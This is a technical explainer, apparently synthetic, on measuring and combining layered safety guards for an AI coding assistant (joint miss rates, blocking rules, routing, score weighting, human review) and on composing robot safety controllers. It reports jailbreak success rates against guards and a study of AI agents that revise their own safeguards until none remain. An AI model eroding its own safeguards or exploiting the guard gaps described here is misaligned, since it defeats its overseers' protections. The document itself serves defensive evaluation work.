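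2. Run every case with no safeguards, using the same model as in the later steps. Then count the safeguards' blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put harmful requests into images and tested two guarded systems, which refused 100 and 91 of 100. A guard that can read images made 99 of the first system's refusals. The second system's guard reads only text and made none.

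3. Run each component alone on the same unaltered cases. Save its verdict, score, threshold and exact version for each case, and check that it stops something.

4. In each region, count the harmful cases that both components miss, that only one misses and that neither misses. Do the same for false alarms on harmless cases. Give confidence intervals, and score escalations both ways.

5. Run the assembled stack on the same cases, in the order it will have in use, and log what each component receives and returns. If the components only block, the result should match step 4 case by case. Investigate every case that doesn't match, since it may reveal an interaction or a broken component.

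6. Remove one component at a time and run the stack again. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes AI agents that revise their own safeguards and can lose redundant ones without any visible drop in protection. In one set of six runs, five ended unprotected. None did when each revision also had to stay safe with any single layer removed. Look at why a removal has an effect, too. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, found on simple test servers that a rate limit seemed to prevent data leaks, but only because it cut the test off before the step that would have caused the leak.

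7. Repeat the runs at least three times, including the one with no safeguards. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs seemed to confirm their earlier result about correlations, and the third overturned it.

8. Have authorised testers attack the assembled stack by more than one method, and report the methods and the effort along with the result.

Suppose the company follows these steps and, for the 400 harmful mixed messages, gets these counts in step 4:

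| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A catches | 50 | 270 | 320 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The joint miss rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 16%, so the company has not met its target of 8%. The error correlation is 0.43 and n is 1.39, similar to the values for a pair of Yang's judges. The company should test any fix on new messages, and no more than 22 in 400 may get past both safeguards.

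### What tests without an adaptive adversary cannot show

Yang and Bhowmik did not test against an adaptive adversary, someone who studies the safeguards and changes tactics after each failure. Yang's joint miss rates describe a fixed collection of 560 harmful actions, two of which (0.4%) got past all five components. An attacker who finds one such action can keep using it, so their success rate could be far higher than 0.4%. A φ near zero on a fixed collection also doesn't show how hard it would be to find cases that both components miss, because nobody was looking for them. The company's 12.5% has the same weakness.

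Testing with an adaptive adversary helps, but the result depends on the adversary. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard model let through 3% of attempts by one automated method and 19% by another, even though the second method made about a thirtieth as many tries. Testing with only the first would have made the guard look far stronger than it was. On Llama-2, none of 300 attempts by the first method got past the full stack of seven. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within their search budget rather than as a miss rate of zero.

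## Choosing which component decides in the overlap

When the company ran both classifiers on its 400 harmful mixed messages, both caught 270 of them, only A caught 50, only B caught 30, and both missed 50. It now needs a rule for turning two verdicts into one decision. Every rule also stops some harmless messages, so the company runs both classifiers on 1,000 harmless mixed messages. A stops 40 of them and B stops 60, including 22 that both stop. These rates of 4% and 6% are a little above the 3% and 4% in the earlier calculation.

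### Either may block, or both must agree

| Rule | Harmful messages missed, of 400 | Harmless messages stopped, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A decides alone | 80 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| B decides alone | 100 (25%) | 60 (6%) |
| Either may block | 50 (12.5%) | 78 (7.8%) |
| Both must agree to block | 130 (32.5%) | 22 (2.2%) |

The company could have worked out from the separate false alarm rates only that "either may block" would stop between 6% and 10% of harmless messages, and "both must agree" between 0% and 4%. The exact figures require both components' verdicts on the same labelled messages.

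No rule in the table gets the misses below 50, because both classifiers pass those 50 messages. The company's limit is 32. To meet that limit, the company needs more than the two verdicts, such as the scores behind them or a third component.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) tested "either may block" inside a small guard model that gives separate verdicts on whether a prompt is unsafe, what kind of harm it involves and which jailbreak technique it uses. When any of the three verdicts could block a prompt, F1 rose from 93.4 to 98.7 on a benchmark of plainly harmful prompts, but fell from 73.0 to 66.9 on another, where the extra verdicts caused more false alarms on borderline prompts. The average over five benchmarks hardly changed, from 87.0 to 87.3. Leaving out the jailbreak verdict gave an average of 87.7, and the team adopted that version, although it chose the rule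 on the same benchmarks it used to report the result. Mixed messages are mostly borderline, so the company should expect a result closer to the fall on the second benchmark than to the rise on the first.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied committees of language models that accept a database query only if every member accepts it. Two or three strong judges were enough to reject much of the faulty code while accepting most of the good code, but the result depended on which models were combined as well as on how many.

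Sometimes one component should decide alone. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, with false alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3% respectively. If either could block a query, adding Llama Guard to ShieldGemma would reduce the miss rate by less than 2 percentage points and raise the false alarm rate to at least 6.4%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries, so a rule that required its agreement to block a query would let at least 54% of the harmful ones through.

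### The miss rate of the whole system

Let m be the miss rate in the mixed region. If A handles plain chat and B handles plain commands, the share of all harmful inputs that the system misses is

M = 0.70 × 2% + 0.26 × 3% + 0.04 × m = 2.18% + 0.04m.

The mixed region adds 0.8 percentage points if A decides alone, for a total of 2.98%. It adds 0.5 points if either component may block (2.68% in total) and 1.3 points if both must agree to block (3.48%). All three totals are above the company's limit of 2.5%.

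With "either may block" in place, the company could get its overall miss rate under 2.5% just by cutting A's miss rate on plain chat from 2% to 1.7%. But one in eight harmful mixed messages would still get through. If mixed messages grew to a fifth of harmful inputs, the original classifiers would miss 4.3% of harmful inputs overall with "either may block" and 5.8% with A deciding alone. So the company should keep its separate 8% limit for mixed messages even when the overall miss rate looks acceptable.

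### Routing errors

The calculation assumes that a router recognises every message correctly and sends chat to A, commands to B and mixed messages to both. A real router makes mistakes, which changes the formula to

M = Σₖ sₖ Σⱼ rₖⱼ mₖⱼ.

Here sₖ is the share of harmful inputs of kind k, rₖⱼ is the fraction of that kind that the router sends to destination j (A, B or both), and mₖⱼ is the miss rate on those inputs at that destination. Some of these miss rates are unknown because nobody has tested B on chat or A on pure commands.

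Suppose the router sends 1% of harmful chat to B and 1% of harmful commands to A. Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, it misroutes 70 chat messages and 26 commands. If the wrong classifier misses all of them, the system misses about 94 more inputs than before, or 0.94 percentage points. In this worst case, a router that is right 99% of the time adds more misses than the whole mixed region does under "either may block".

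Routing errors on mixed messages can also cancel the benefit of the second classifier. Suppose the router misclassifies 40 of the 400 as plain chat and sends them only to A. If those 40 were a random selection, about 3 more messages would get through, because 30 of the 400 are caught only by B. But a router that misses commands buried in prose probably misses the same ones as A. All 30 could be among the 40, and the miss rate would return to 20%. The company therefore has to measure each mₖⱼ on the messages that the router sends there. It can also send every doubtful message to both classifiers, but this would cause more false alarms.

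Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, measured how much accuracy depends on the router. Their system, RouteGuard, has five small guard models that each specialise in one area, such as cybersecurity. The router sends each conversation to one or more of these specialists, and the system flags the conversation if any of them does. Using more than one matters because 35% of the unsafe conversations in their benchmark broke rules in several categories. The system correctly classified 89.2% of conversations as safe or unsafe with RouteGuard's best router, and between 71% and 80% with four simpler routers and the same specialists.

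A single guard model trained on the same data also reached 89.2%, so splitting the work did not improve the basic decision. On data from unfamiliar sources, RouteGuard scored 87.1%, against 84.8% for the best single guard. It had clearer advantages in naming the type of harm and in letting developers add a specialist without retraining the others. RouteGuard's router can also skip the specialists when a conversation looks harmless, so a harmful conversation that it misclassifies this way gets no further check.

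Before building a router, the company should ask whether it would beat a fixed choice. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined routers that choose which of two language models answers a request, testing them on categories of request left out of their training. On average, the router's rate of harmful answers was 3.6 points higher than that of the better model in hindsight, but 0.7 points lower than that of the model that had looked better in training. Only the second comparison is fair, because no company can choose in hindsight. In 91% of these tests, the router sent every request to the model that a fixed choice would have used. Quoting the miss rate of the best row in the table above would also rely on hindsight, so the company should choose a rule on half of its mixed messages and measure it on the other half.

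### Weighing the scores

Most classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Under every rule so far, a message that both classifiers score just below their thresholds gets through, although two near misses can be strong evidence of harm. Suppose one message in ten is harmful, and each classifier, correctly calibrated, gives a message a 45% chance of being harmful. Each score alone raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to about 0.8:1, a factor of 7.4. If the two classifiers respond to unrelated evidence, both factors apply and the probability of harm is 86%. If they respond to the same words, the second score adds no information and the probability stays at 45%.

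A learned combiner estimates from data how much weight each score deserves. It usually works on logits, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and adds them up:

z = w₀ + w_A z_A + w_B z_B.

To fit the weights, the company needs mixed messages with both scores and a correct label, including harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a combiner in Anthropic's cascade, where a probe that uses little compute selects the exchanges that a classifier then checks. For those exchanges, the system decides whether to block using a score of 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the model, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. They also did better than two classifiers together, and their scores were less correlated with each other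 than the two classifiers' scores were. The team tuned the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. Human attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against an earlier cascade without the probe. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement could be chance. The roughly eightfold reduction in computation is much clearer.

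### Why scores from different tests are not comparable

Suppose A's developer calibrated its scores on data in which half the messages were harmful, and B's developer used data in which a tenth were. Both classifiers give a message a score of 70%, which means odds of harm of 2.3 to 1. The message's content raised the odds to that level from 1 to 1 for A and from 1 to 9 for B, so B's score reflects evidence nine times as strong. A rule such as "trust the more confident classifier" would treat the two scores as equal.

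Correcting for the share of harmful messages is not enough in the mixed region, because the relationship between a classifier's score and actual harm may also differ there. For example, thirty-nine lines of friendly prose can lower A's score regardless of what the fortieth line contains. The company can recalibrate each classifier by fitting p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bz)) to labelled mixed messages, where z is the classifier's logit and a and b are fitted parameters. Fitting the combiner directly recalibrates both classifiers at once.

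The company's labelled set has 400 harmful messages per 1,000 harmless ones, but traffic may have only one per 1,000. To get accurate probabilities for traffic, the company has to lower the constant (a or w₀) by ln(0.4 / 0.001) ≈ 6.0. It should then check the result on messages it did not use for fitting.

If the company only wants comparable thresholds, it can set each classifier to stop the same share of the same harmless mixed messages. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a public collection of chats, setting every classifier they compared to refuse 0.1% of them. Thresholds set on a small sample are imprecise. With 1,000 harmless messages, a 1% threshold depends on only 10 of them, so the actual false alarm rate could be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

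Data from outside the band is a poor substitute for data from within it. *CorrectGuard* tested models that predict a guard's mistakes on unfamiliar datasets, and even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 points on average. The ranking of verdicts by reliability remained useful, so such a model can help select doubtful cases, but the company shouldn't read its scores as probabilities.

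### Passing the case to a person

The company could accept the verdict when A and B agree and send disagreements to a reviewer. Reviewers would then see 80 of the 400 harmful messages and 56 of every 1,000 harmless ones. If they stop 80% of the harmful messages they see, they miss 16. Adding the 50 that both classifiers passed gives 66 missed messages, a miss rate of 16.5%. If reviewers wrongly stop 10% of the harmless messages they see, the false alarm rate is 2.8%, including harmless messages that both classifiers blocked. Review misses more harmful messages than "either may block" but stops far fewer harmless ones.

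If there are 1,000 harmless mixed messages for every harmful one, reviewers would see 280 harmless messages for each harmful one, and people who see that many false alarms start approving messages without reading them.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard to choose between executing an AI agent's action, asking the user and refusing. They count two errors, asking needlessly and executing an action that the guard should have asked about. Most of the models they compared avoided one error by making the other. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in only 3.7% of cases but executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. Adjusting a single threshold in Chen and colleagues' guard reduces one error and increases the other, without retraining. Changing the threshold can't turn a refusal into a question. This restriction would also be sensible for the coding assistant.

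Researchers call the general problem learning to defer. The system passes a case on when the reviewer is likely enough to do better to justify the review. This requires an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, which can change during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) feed the reviewer's recent results into the decision. On image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, their method made better use of a reviewer whose accuracy varied than earlier methods did. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with overloaded reviewers, whose feedback arrives late and covers only some cases. If the company sends only disagreements for review, it gets no feedback on the messages that both classifiers passed. Sending a small random sample of those messages as well would provide some.

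### Passing the case to a third component

A third classifier that sees only disagreements can't help with the 50 messages that both A and B pass. To meet the limit of 32, it has to check messages in the mixed region that both pass, and catch at least 18 of those 50. Its overall miss rate doesn't reliably predict whether it can, because these messages are probably the hardest for it too. It will also add false alarms.

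A cascade can also pass only the uncertain cases to the next component. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on a probe's score and sends prompts that fall between them to a more expensive language model. The combination could beat either alone, but beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found the same with a chain of judges that look for false statements. For some kinds of false statement, accuracy peaked when the first judge passed on 20% to 30% of cases, and for one kind, passing on any cases lowered it.

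The expensive component isn't better on every kind of attack. Google's selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But on attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini missed 20.7%. The company should therefore confirm that the third component does better on the cases it would receive before setting the thresholds on mixed messages.

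Deferral can also leave the first component little to decide. The guards in *CorrectGuard* were wrong on 33% to 44% of test cases. Reducing the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10% meant accepting only 24% to 36% of all verdicts.

### Decisions for the system's owner

Choosing a rule also requires judging how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The Google team expresses its judgement as weights of 5 on the miss rate, 50 on the false alarm rate for ordinary traffic, and 2 on the false alarm rate for harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Which rule in the table these weights favour depends on how harmless mixed messages are classified, which more testing would not settle. The weights favour "both must agree" if those messages count as ordinary traffic, and "either may block" if they count as questions that resemble attacks.

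Some disagreements between A and B arise because their developers want different policies, not because either component made an error. The developers still disagree, for example, about users who claim to be administrators. When such a user asks to delete backups, A passes the message and B blocks it, and both are right by their own rules. The rule "either may block" then applies the stricter policy without anyone explicitly choosing it, and "both must agree" applies the looser one in the same way. A weighted score applies a mixture of the two policies that nobody could write down.

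The system's owner should choose the policy first, and the company should then relabel its test messages and recalculate. Suppose 12 of the 30 harmful messages that only B caught came from users who claimed to be administrators. Under A's policy those 12 are harmless, so A misses 68 of 388 harmful messages instead of 80 of 400, and B has 12 more false alarms.

Song and colleagues' benchmark for image guards separates facts from policy, and the company could copy this approach. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a written rule then turned those facts into "block" or "pass" under each policy. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts. For the coding assistant, the classifiers could report whether a message contains a command that deletes data and whether the user claims permission, and the owner's rule would determine what happens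 next.

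## Combining and switching between safety controllers

Two controllers can issue commands that a car cannot carry out together, such as braking hard and holding its speed, so a rule like "either may block" does not work for them. Engineers can instead look for one command that satisfies both controllers, average the two commands, or use only one controller at a time.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

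A controller makes a set of states forward invariant if the machine never leaves the set once it is inside. For the car approaching a wall, this is the set of states where h = 2ad − v² is zero or positive, so that the car can still stop. A controller could let the car speed up until h reaches zero and then brake with full force, but a small error at that moment would put the car into the wall. Engineers therefore prefer a condition that also limits the car before it reaches the edge of the set. A smooth function h is a control barrier function if, in every state x of the set, the machine can carry out some command u for which

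ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The inequality allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set but only slowly near the edge. At the edge, where h = 0, h cannot fall at all, so a machine that always obeys the inequality can approach the edge but never cross it.

For the car, ḣ = −2v(a + u), where u is the acceleration, so the inequality becomes u ≤ −a + αh/(2v). Suppose a = 1, α = 1 and the wall is 10 metres away. At 3 m/s the car may still accelerate at up to 0.83 m/s². At 4 m/s it must brake with at least half its maximum force, and at 4.47 m/s it must brake fully.

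A safety filter built on h changes the proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality. If there are several hazards, engineers usually write one function for each and have the filter satisfy all the inequalities. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) calls the inequalities compatible in a given state if at least one command satisfies them all.

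### Two correct functions and no safe command

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example of two control barrier functions that are each correct but not compatible. A vehicle can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each of two axes, forwards or backwards (u₁) and left or right (u₂). It is moving at 1 m/s straight towards the corner where two walls meet, 0.25 metres away. The angle of the corner depends on a parameter γ and is a right angle when γ = 1.

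If only the left wall existed, the vehicle could brake fully and steer fully right, and it would touch the wall's line after half a second without crossing it. If only the right wall existed, it could brake fully and steer fully left with the same result. But with both walls present, steering fully right takes it into the right wall after a quarter of a second.

In this state the two barrier inequalities are

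u₁ + u₂ ≤ −2 for the left wall, and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2 for the right wall.

Adding them gives u₁ ≤ −2, which is twice the vehicle's maximum braking. Braking fully in a straight line doesn't help either, because the vehicle needs 0.5 metres to stop and reaches the corner at about 0.7 metres per second.

Each function's proof is sound for its own wall, and the vehicle's state lies in both safe sets, but their overlap contains states from which a crash is unavoidable. This problem is called joint infeasibility. Testing beside a single wall would never expose it, because it arises only where the edges of the two safe sets meet.

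### Reserving control authority and removing bad states

Breeden and Panagou's first remedy is to design each function as if the vehicle had weaker actuators, which leaves some force in reserve for the other function. Suppose each function is designed using only commands with |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1. The strongest of these directly away from the left wall is (−0.5, −0.5), and the strongest directly away from the right wall is (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is (−1, 0), which is full straight-line braking. The vehicle can carry out this combined command, which slows its approach to each wall as much as the command designed for that wall. Each function now allows at most 0.71 metres per second at 0.25 metres from the corner, which is the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time.

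The lower speed limit applies even beside a single wall, where the vehicle doesn't need the reserve. The method also requires that pushing away from one hazard doesn't push the vehicle towards the other. This condition fails in a corner sharper than a right angle. With γ = 1.25, the corner is about 77 degrees. Even with some force in reserve, Breeden and Panagou's two functions allow a speed of 1 metre per second at 0.48 metres from the corner, but the vehicle needs 0.5 metres to stop.

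In such cases, an algorithm can remove the states in which no command satisfies both inequalities. It searches for these states where the edges of two safe sets meet, then adds a new barrier function that excludes them. It repeats the search because the new function may conflict with the old ones. For the sharp corner, it is enough to add a third function that treats the tip as another wall. In a simulation of a rotating body whose instrument must not point in either of two directions, the algorithm found two groups of bad states and finished after adding two functions. In other systems, it may not finish, or it may shrink the safe set until nothing is left.

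The same problem occurs in shields, which are programs that override a learned controller's unsafe actions. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into a grid and lists the actions that each shield allows in each cell. In its small example, one shield forbids state g and another forbids state f. Both allow state e, but every action from e leads to f or g, so no action from e is on both lists. The method removes e and every action that could lead to it, and repeats this until no dead ends remain. If each original shield allowed every action that is safe on the grid, the combined shield does too, so this method does not need the kind of reserve that Breeden and Panagou's first remedy requires. In robot navigation tests, it was up to five times faster than computing a new shield, but a single update could take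 a few seconds, which is too slow for a car in traffic.

### Checking compatibility in advance

Engineers would rather prove that inequalities are compatible than search for exceptions. Cohen and colleagues proved that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the controller can steer each quantity independently, but they assumed that commands can be as strong as necessary. In the right-angled corner, the command (−2, 0) would satisfy both inequalities, but the vehicle can't carry it out.

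*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for actuator limits in machines with linear equations of motion. For the car between an obstacle ahead and a lorry behind, its test is whether the largest lower limit on the acceleration u is no greater than the smallest upper limit, counting the actuator limits among them. Suppose the obstacle requires u ≤ −0.5 and the lorry requires u ≥ −0.7. Any acceleration between those values satisfies both. If the lorry moves closer and requires u ≥ −0.3, no acceleration satisfies both. If the lorry stays back but ice limits braking to 0.4, so that u ≥ −0.4, there is again no solution.

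If the hazards act along several directions, engineers can apply the test to each direction separately, as long as the actuators can push in each one independently. The vehicle in the corner can push away from either wall with a force of 2, but not from both at once, so its engineers would need the more general form of the test.

A linear program, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly, can apply the test to a whole region of states and choose α at the same time. A larger α allows more commands inside the safe set, but it can't resolve a conflict at the edge, where h is zero and α has no effect. In related work, *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) checks only the corner points of a region and gives conditions under which the result holds for every state between them.

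### Averaging two commands

Suppose a delivery robot is heading straight for a post. One controller steers left around it and another steers right by the same angle. Both commands are safe, but their average sends the robot into the post.

Averaging is safe if the safe commands form a convex set, meaning that every command on the straight line between two safe ones is also safe. A barrier inequality often guarantees this. Breeden and Panagou point out that if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, ḣ also depends linearly on the command. If two commands then satisfy the inequality for the same function in the same state, so does every weighted average of them, as long as the commands that the actuators can carry out also form a convex set. For example, if the car must brake by at least 0.5, commands to brake by 0.6 and 0.9 average to 0.75, which is also enough.

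With several functions, the average of two commands is guaranteed to satisfy all the inequalities only if both commands do. In the corner, (−1, −1) satisfies only the inequality for the left wall and (−1, 1) only the one for the right wall. Their average, (−1, 0), satisfies neither. At the post, one command is safe under the function for passing on the left and the other under the function for passing on the right. Knowing that two controllers are each safe therefore isn't enough to justify averaging their commands.

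In practice, engineers usually blend an ordinary controller with a backup:

u = (1 − σ)u_ordinary + σu_backup,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches the edge of its safe set. This gives smoother commands than an abrupt switch. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that the two commands may cancel each other or bring the machine to rest somewhere that neither controller intended. They add that a blend is hard to prove safe, and that the proof may require the backup to intervene earlier than necessary.

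*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by setting σ to 1 throughout the backup controller's safe set. Only the backup controller acts there, so its existing proof still holds. When the machine is outside that set, a different controller can bring it back.

### Switching and dwell time

The usual design for switching is the Simplex architecture, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. The architecture has a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simpler backup controller that is proven safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. The module has to switch to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can recover. It also has to time the switch back correctly, because switching at the wrong moments can make the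 machine unstable even though each controller is stable alone.

An invented example shows how. A robot has a slow controller that drives at 1 metre per second and steers hard, and a fast one that drives at 10 metres per second and steers gently. Let x be the robot's distance from its path in metres and θ its heading error in radians. For small errors,

slow: ẋ = θ, θ̇ = −10x − 0.2θ

fast: ẋ = 10θ, θ̇ = −x − 0.2θ.

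Under either controller alone, the robot weaves from side to side of the path, and the swings shrink by about 10% per second. But the swings grow if the robot switches to the fast controller whenever it reaches the path and to the slow one whenever it stops moving away from the path. Suppose the robot starts 1 centimetre from the path under the slow controller. Half a second later, it crosses the path with a heading error of 0.03 radians. The fast controller takes over and, at ten times the speed, the robot ends up 9 centimetres off the path in another half-second. After one more second of this switching, it is about 80 centimetres off. The slow controller turns distance error into heading error, and the fast one turns that into a larger distance error, because the robot speeds up just as it starts to leave the path and slows down just as it starts to return.

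A dwell time is the minimum time a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. In the example, the error can grow about threefold after a switch before the steady 10% decline makes up for it. With a dwell time of 12 seconds, the error is smaller at the end of each period than at the start. Engineers can also require an average dwell time, which permits some quick switches if the others are far enough apart.

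In the 2025 paper, Jäger and colleagues apply the dwell time only to switches back to the high-performance controller, since waiting to switch to the backup could be dangerous. They also point out that a stable system can still be unsafe. For example, a robot whose swings are shrinking can still hit something.

### Switching across a union of safe regions

When only one controller acts at a time, it has to satisfy only its own inequality, so switching between controllers can avoid cases where no command satisfies all the inequalities at once. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that if a machine can stay inside each of several regions once it is there, it can also stay inside their union. Any point in the union lies in at least one of the regions, and some series of commands keeps the machine in that region.

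A robot can safely use the union of two controllers' regions only if each region excludes every hazard. The regions for passing a post on the left and on the right both exclude the post, so the robot can use either. In a corner, the controller for the left wall ignores the right wall, so its region includes states in which the vehicle has already gone through the right wall. Controllers for different hazards therefore have to work in the intersection of their regions, where they can conflict, while controllers that avoid the same hazards in different ways can work in the union.

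*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) proves that a machine stays in the union of its controllers' regions if it meets two conditions. At every moment, it must be inside the active controller's region, and some command strictly within the actuator limits must satisfy that region's inequality with room to spare. It must also switch controllers only finitely many times in any finite period. Otherwise it could switch faster and faster until no controller was in charge for any length of time. Engineers also have to check that the union contains no unsafe states.

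Two thresholds prevent endless switching. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are a robot's distances in metres from the edges of two regions, measured from inside. If the robot could switch whenever it was within 0.2 metres of the active region's edge, it could switch back and forth without end at a point close to both edges. Under Jiang and Clark's rule, it leaves the first controller only when h₁ has fallen to a lower threshold, such as 0.2, and h₂ is at or above a higher one, such as 0.5. It can't leave the second controller until h₂ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so it has to travel at least 0.3 metres first. At a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, that takes at least 0.2 seconds. In general, the time between switches is at least

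(η_h − η_l) / (LD),

where η_h and η_l are the two thresholds, L is the most that h can change per unit of change in the state, and D is the greatest speed at which the state can change. If no other region meets the higher threshold, the active controller keeps the robot in its own region.

This minimum time has a different purpose from a dwell time for stability. An interval of 0.2 seconds would not have prevented the growing swings in the earlier example, where the robot switched only about every half-second. In Jiang and Clark's method, the edges of the regions limit the swings.

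This rule requires each function to be valid throughout its own region. Jiang and Clark also give a rule for functions that are valid in only part of their regions. It switches controllers when the active controller's margin, meaning the room for manoeuvre its inequality leaves, is below one threshold and another controller's margin is above a higher threshold. Their condition guarantees that some controller has at least a small margin in every state, but that margin can be below the higher threshold. An engineer using this rule should therefore also check that whenever the active controller's margin is too low, another controller has enough margin to take over.

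The second rule also takes longer to verify. For four regions around a square obstacle, the check took 0.16 seconds for the first rule and 49 seconds for the second. Verifying one complicated function that covered less of the safe area took 197 seconds. The time for the second rule depends on how the regions overlap, because the program examines each combination separately. In another test with three regions, the second rule took 76 seconds to verify when only neighbouring regions overlapped and 463 seconds when all three did. The first rule took about 1.1 seconds in both cases.

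Ong and colleagues cover the union with a single continuous filter instead of switching. The filter can relax the inequality of any function that doesn't have the highest value in the current state. Where two functions tie for the highest value, it can't relax either inequality, so one command has to satisfy both. No command can do this if the robot is directly in front of the post and at the last point from which it can pass on either side. A switching rule can choose a side and keep to it. In simulations of two spacecraft with weak actuators, where the tie caused no such conflict, the filter gave a much larger safe region than the standard method.

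If the next controller's region doesn't yet contain the machine's state, the machine has to wait to switch. Corsi and colleagues handle this for a robot exploring an unknown area by treating everything the robot can't see as unsafe. The current shield keeps the robot inside the visible area until a new shield covers the robot's position.

### A robot with two backup controllers

In the 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex architecture with two backup controllers on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. One backup drives at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5, and the slower one is proven to recover from more states. Before each action, the decision module predicts where the action would take the robot, and allows the action if at least one backup could recover from there. If neither could, the backup that passed the previous check takes over. During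 the recovery, the decision module can switch from the slower backup to the faster one.

The first tests used the same equations as the proofs. In each run, a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The decision module looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within 1 metre in all 1,000 runs of each setup. Having both backups available helped only slightly, as the main controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with a single backup.

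The next simulator included wheel slip and sensor noise, which the proofs had left out, and the last tests used the real robot. These are the largest distances from the path on circular tracks:

| Look-ahead | Simulator with slip, one backup | Real robot, one backup | Real robot, both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
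| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The real robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path with a look-ahead of one step, which had been enough for the equations. Ten steps were enough in the simulator, but only a look-ahead of 15 steps kept the real robot within 1 metre of its path in every setup.

With ten steps and a single backup available, the robot stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions, so testing each backup alone would have suggested that ten steps were enough. With both backups available, it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, each time when the decision module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Three violations are too few to be conclusive, but a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if adding the second backup had no effect.

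Jäger and colleagues then drove the robot on an urban route with a neural network as the main controller. It stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs, with about one short intervention per run. They used a look-ahead of 12 steps, although only 15 had worked in every earlier setup. They describe the choice of look-ahead as tuning and want to replace it with a proof that accounts for wheel slip and motor delays.

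Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, build some tolerance for such errors into the proof. They certify only a recovery controller, not the ordinary one, together with a tube of states around a reference path. If the robot switches to recovery anywhere in the tube, its distance from the path after t seconds is at most e^(−ct) times what it was at the switch, where c is a known rate. This rate also determines how much error a tube of a given size can absorb. At the edge of a tube of radius r, recovery pulls the robot inwards at a speed of at least cr, so disturbances that push it outwards more slowly than that can't force it out. With c = 0.5 per second and r = 1 metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

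The ordinary controller runs unaltered until a scheduled switch to the recovery controller. The switch must happen before the robot leaves the tube. Berrueta and colleagues prefer this to blending the two controllers' commands, because a blended command follows neither the intended behaviour nor the certified fallback. In the rain, their method repeatedly brought a full-size driverless racing car back from a fast line at the limit of its grip. The proof still depends on a good model of how the car behaves under the recovery controller everywhere in the tube.

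### How uncertainty shrinks the overlap

All these rules require knowing which region the machine is in, but the machine has only an estimate of its state. Suppose a car has one controller for dry roads, valid when the friction coefficient is at least 0.5, and one for wet roads, valid when it is at most 0.6, so both are valid from 0.5 to 0.6. If the friction estimate can be wrong by up to 0.03, the car can safely use the dry-road controller only when the estimate is at least 0.53, and the wet-road controller only when it is at most 0.57. The range of estimates where it can safely use either controller is therefore 0.04 wide instead of 0.10. If the error can be as large as 0.05, that range shrinks to the single value 0.55.

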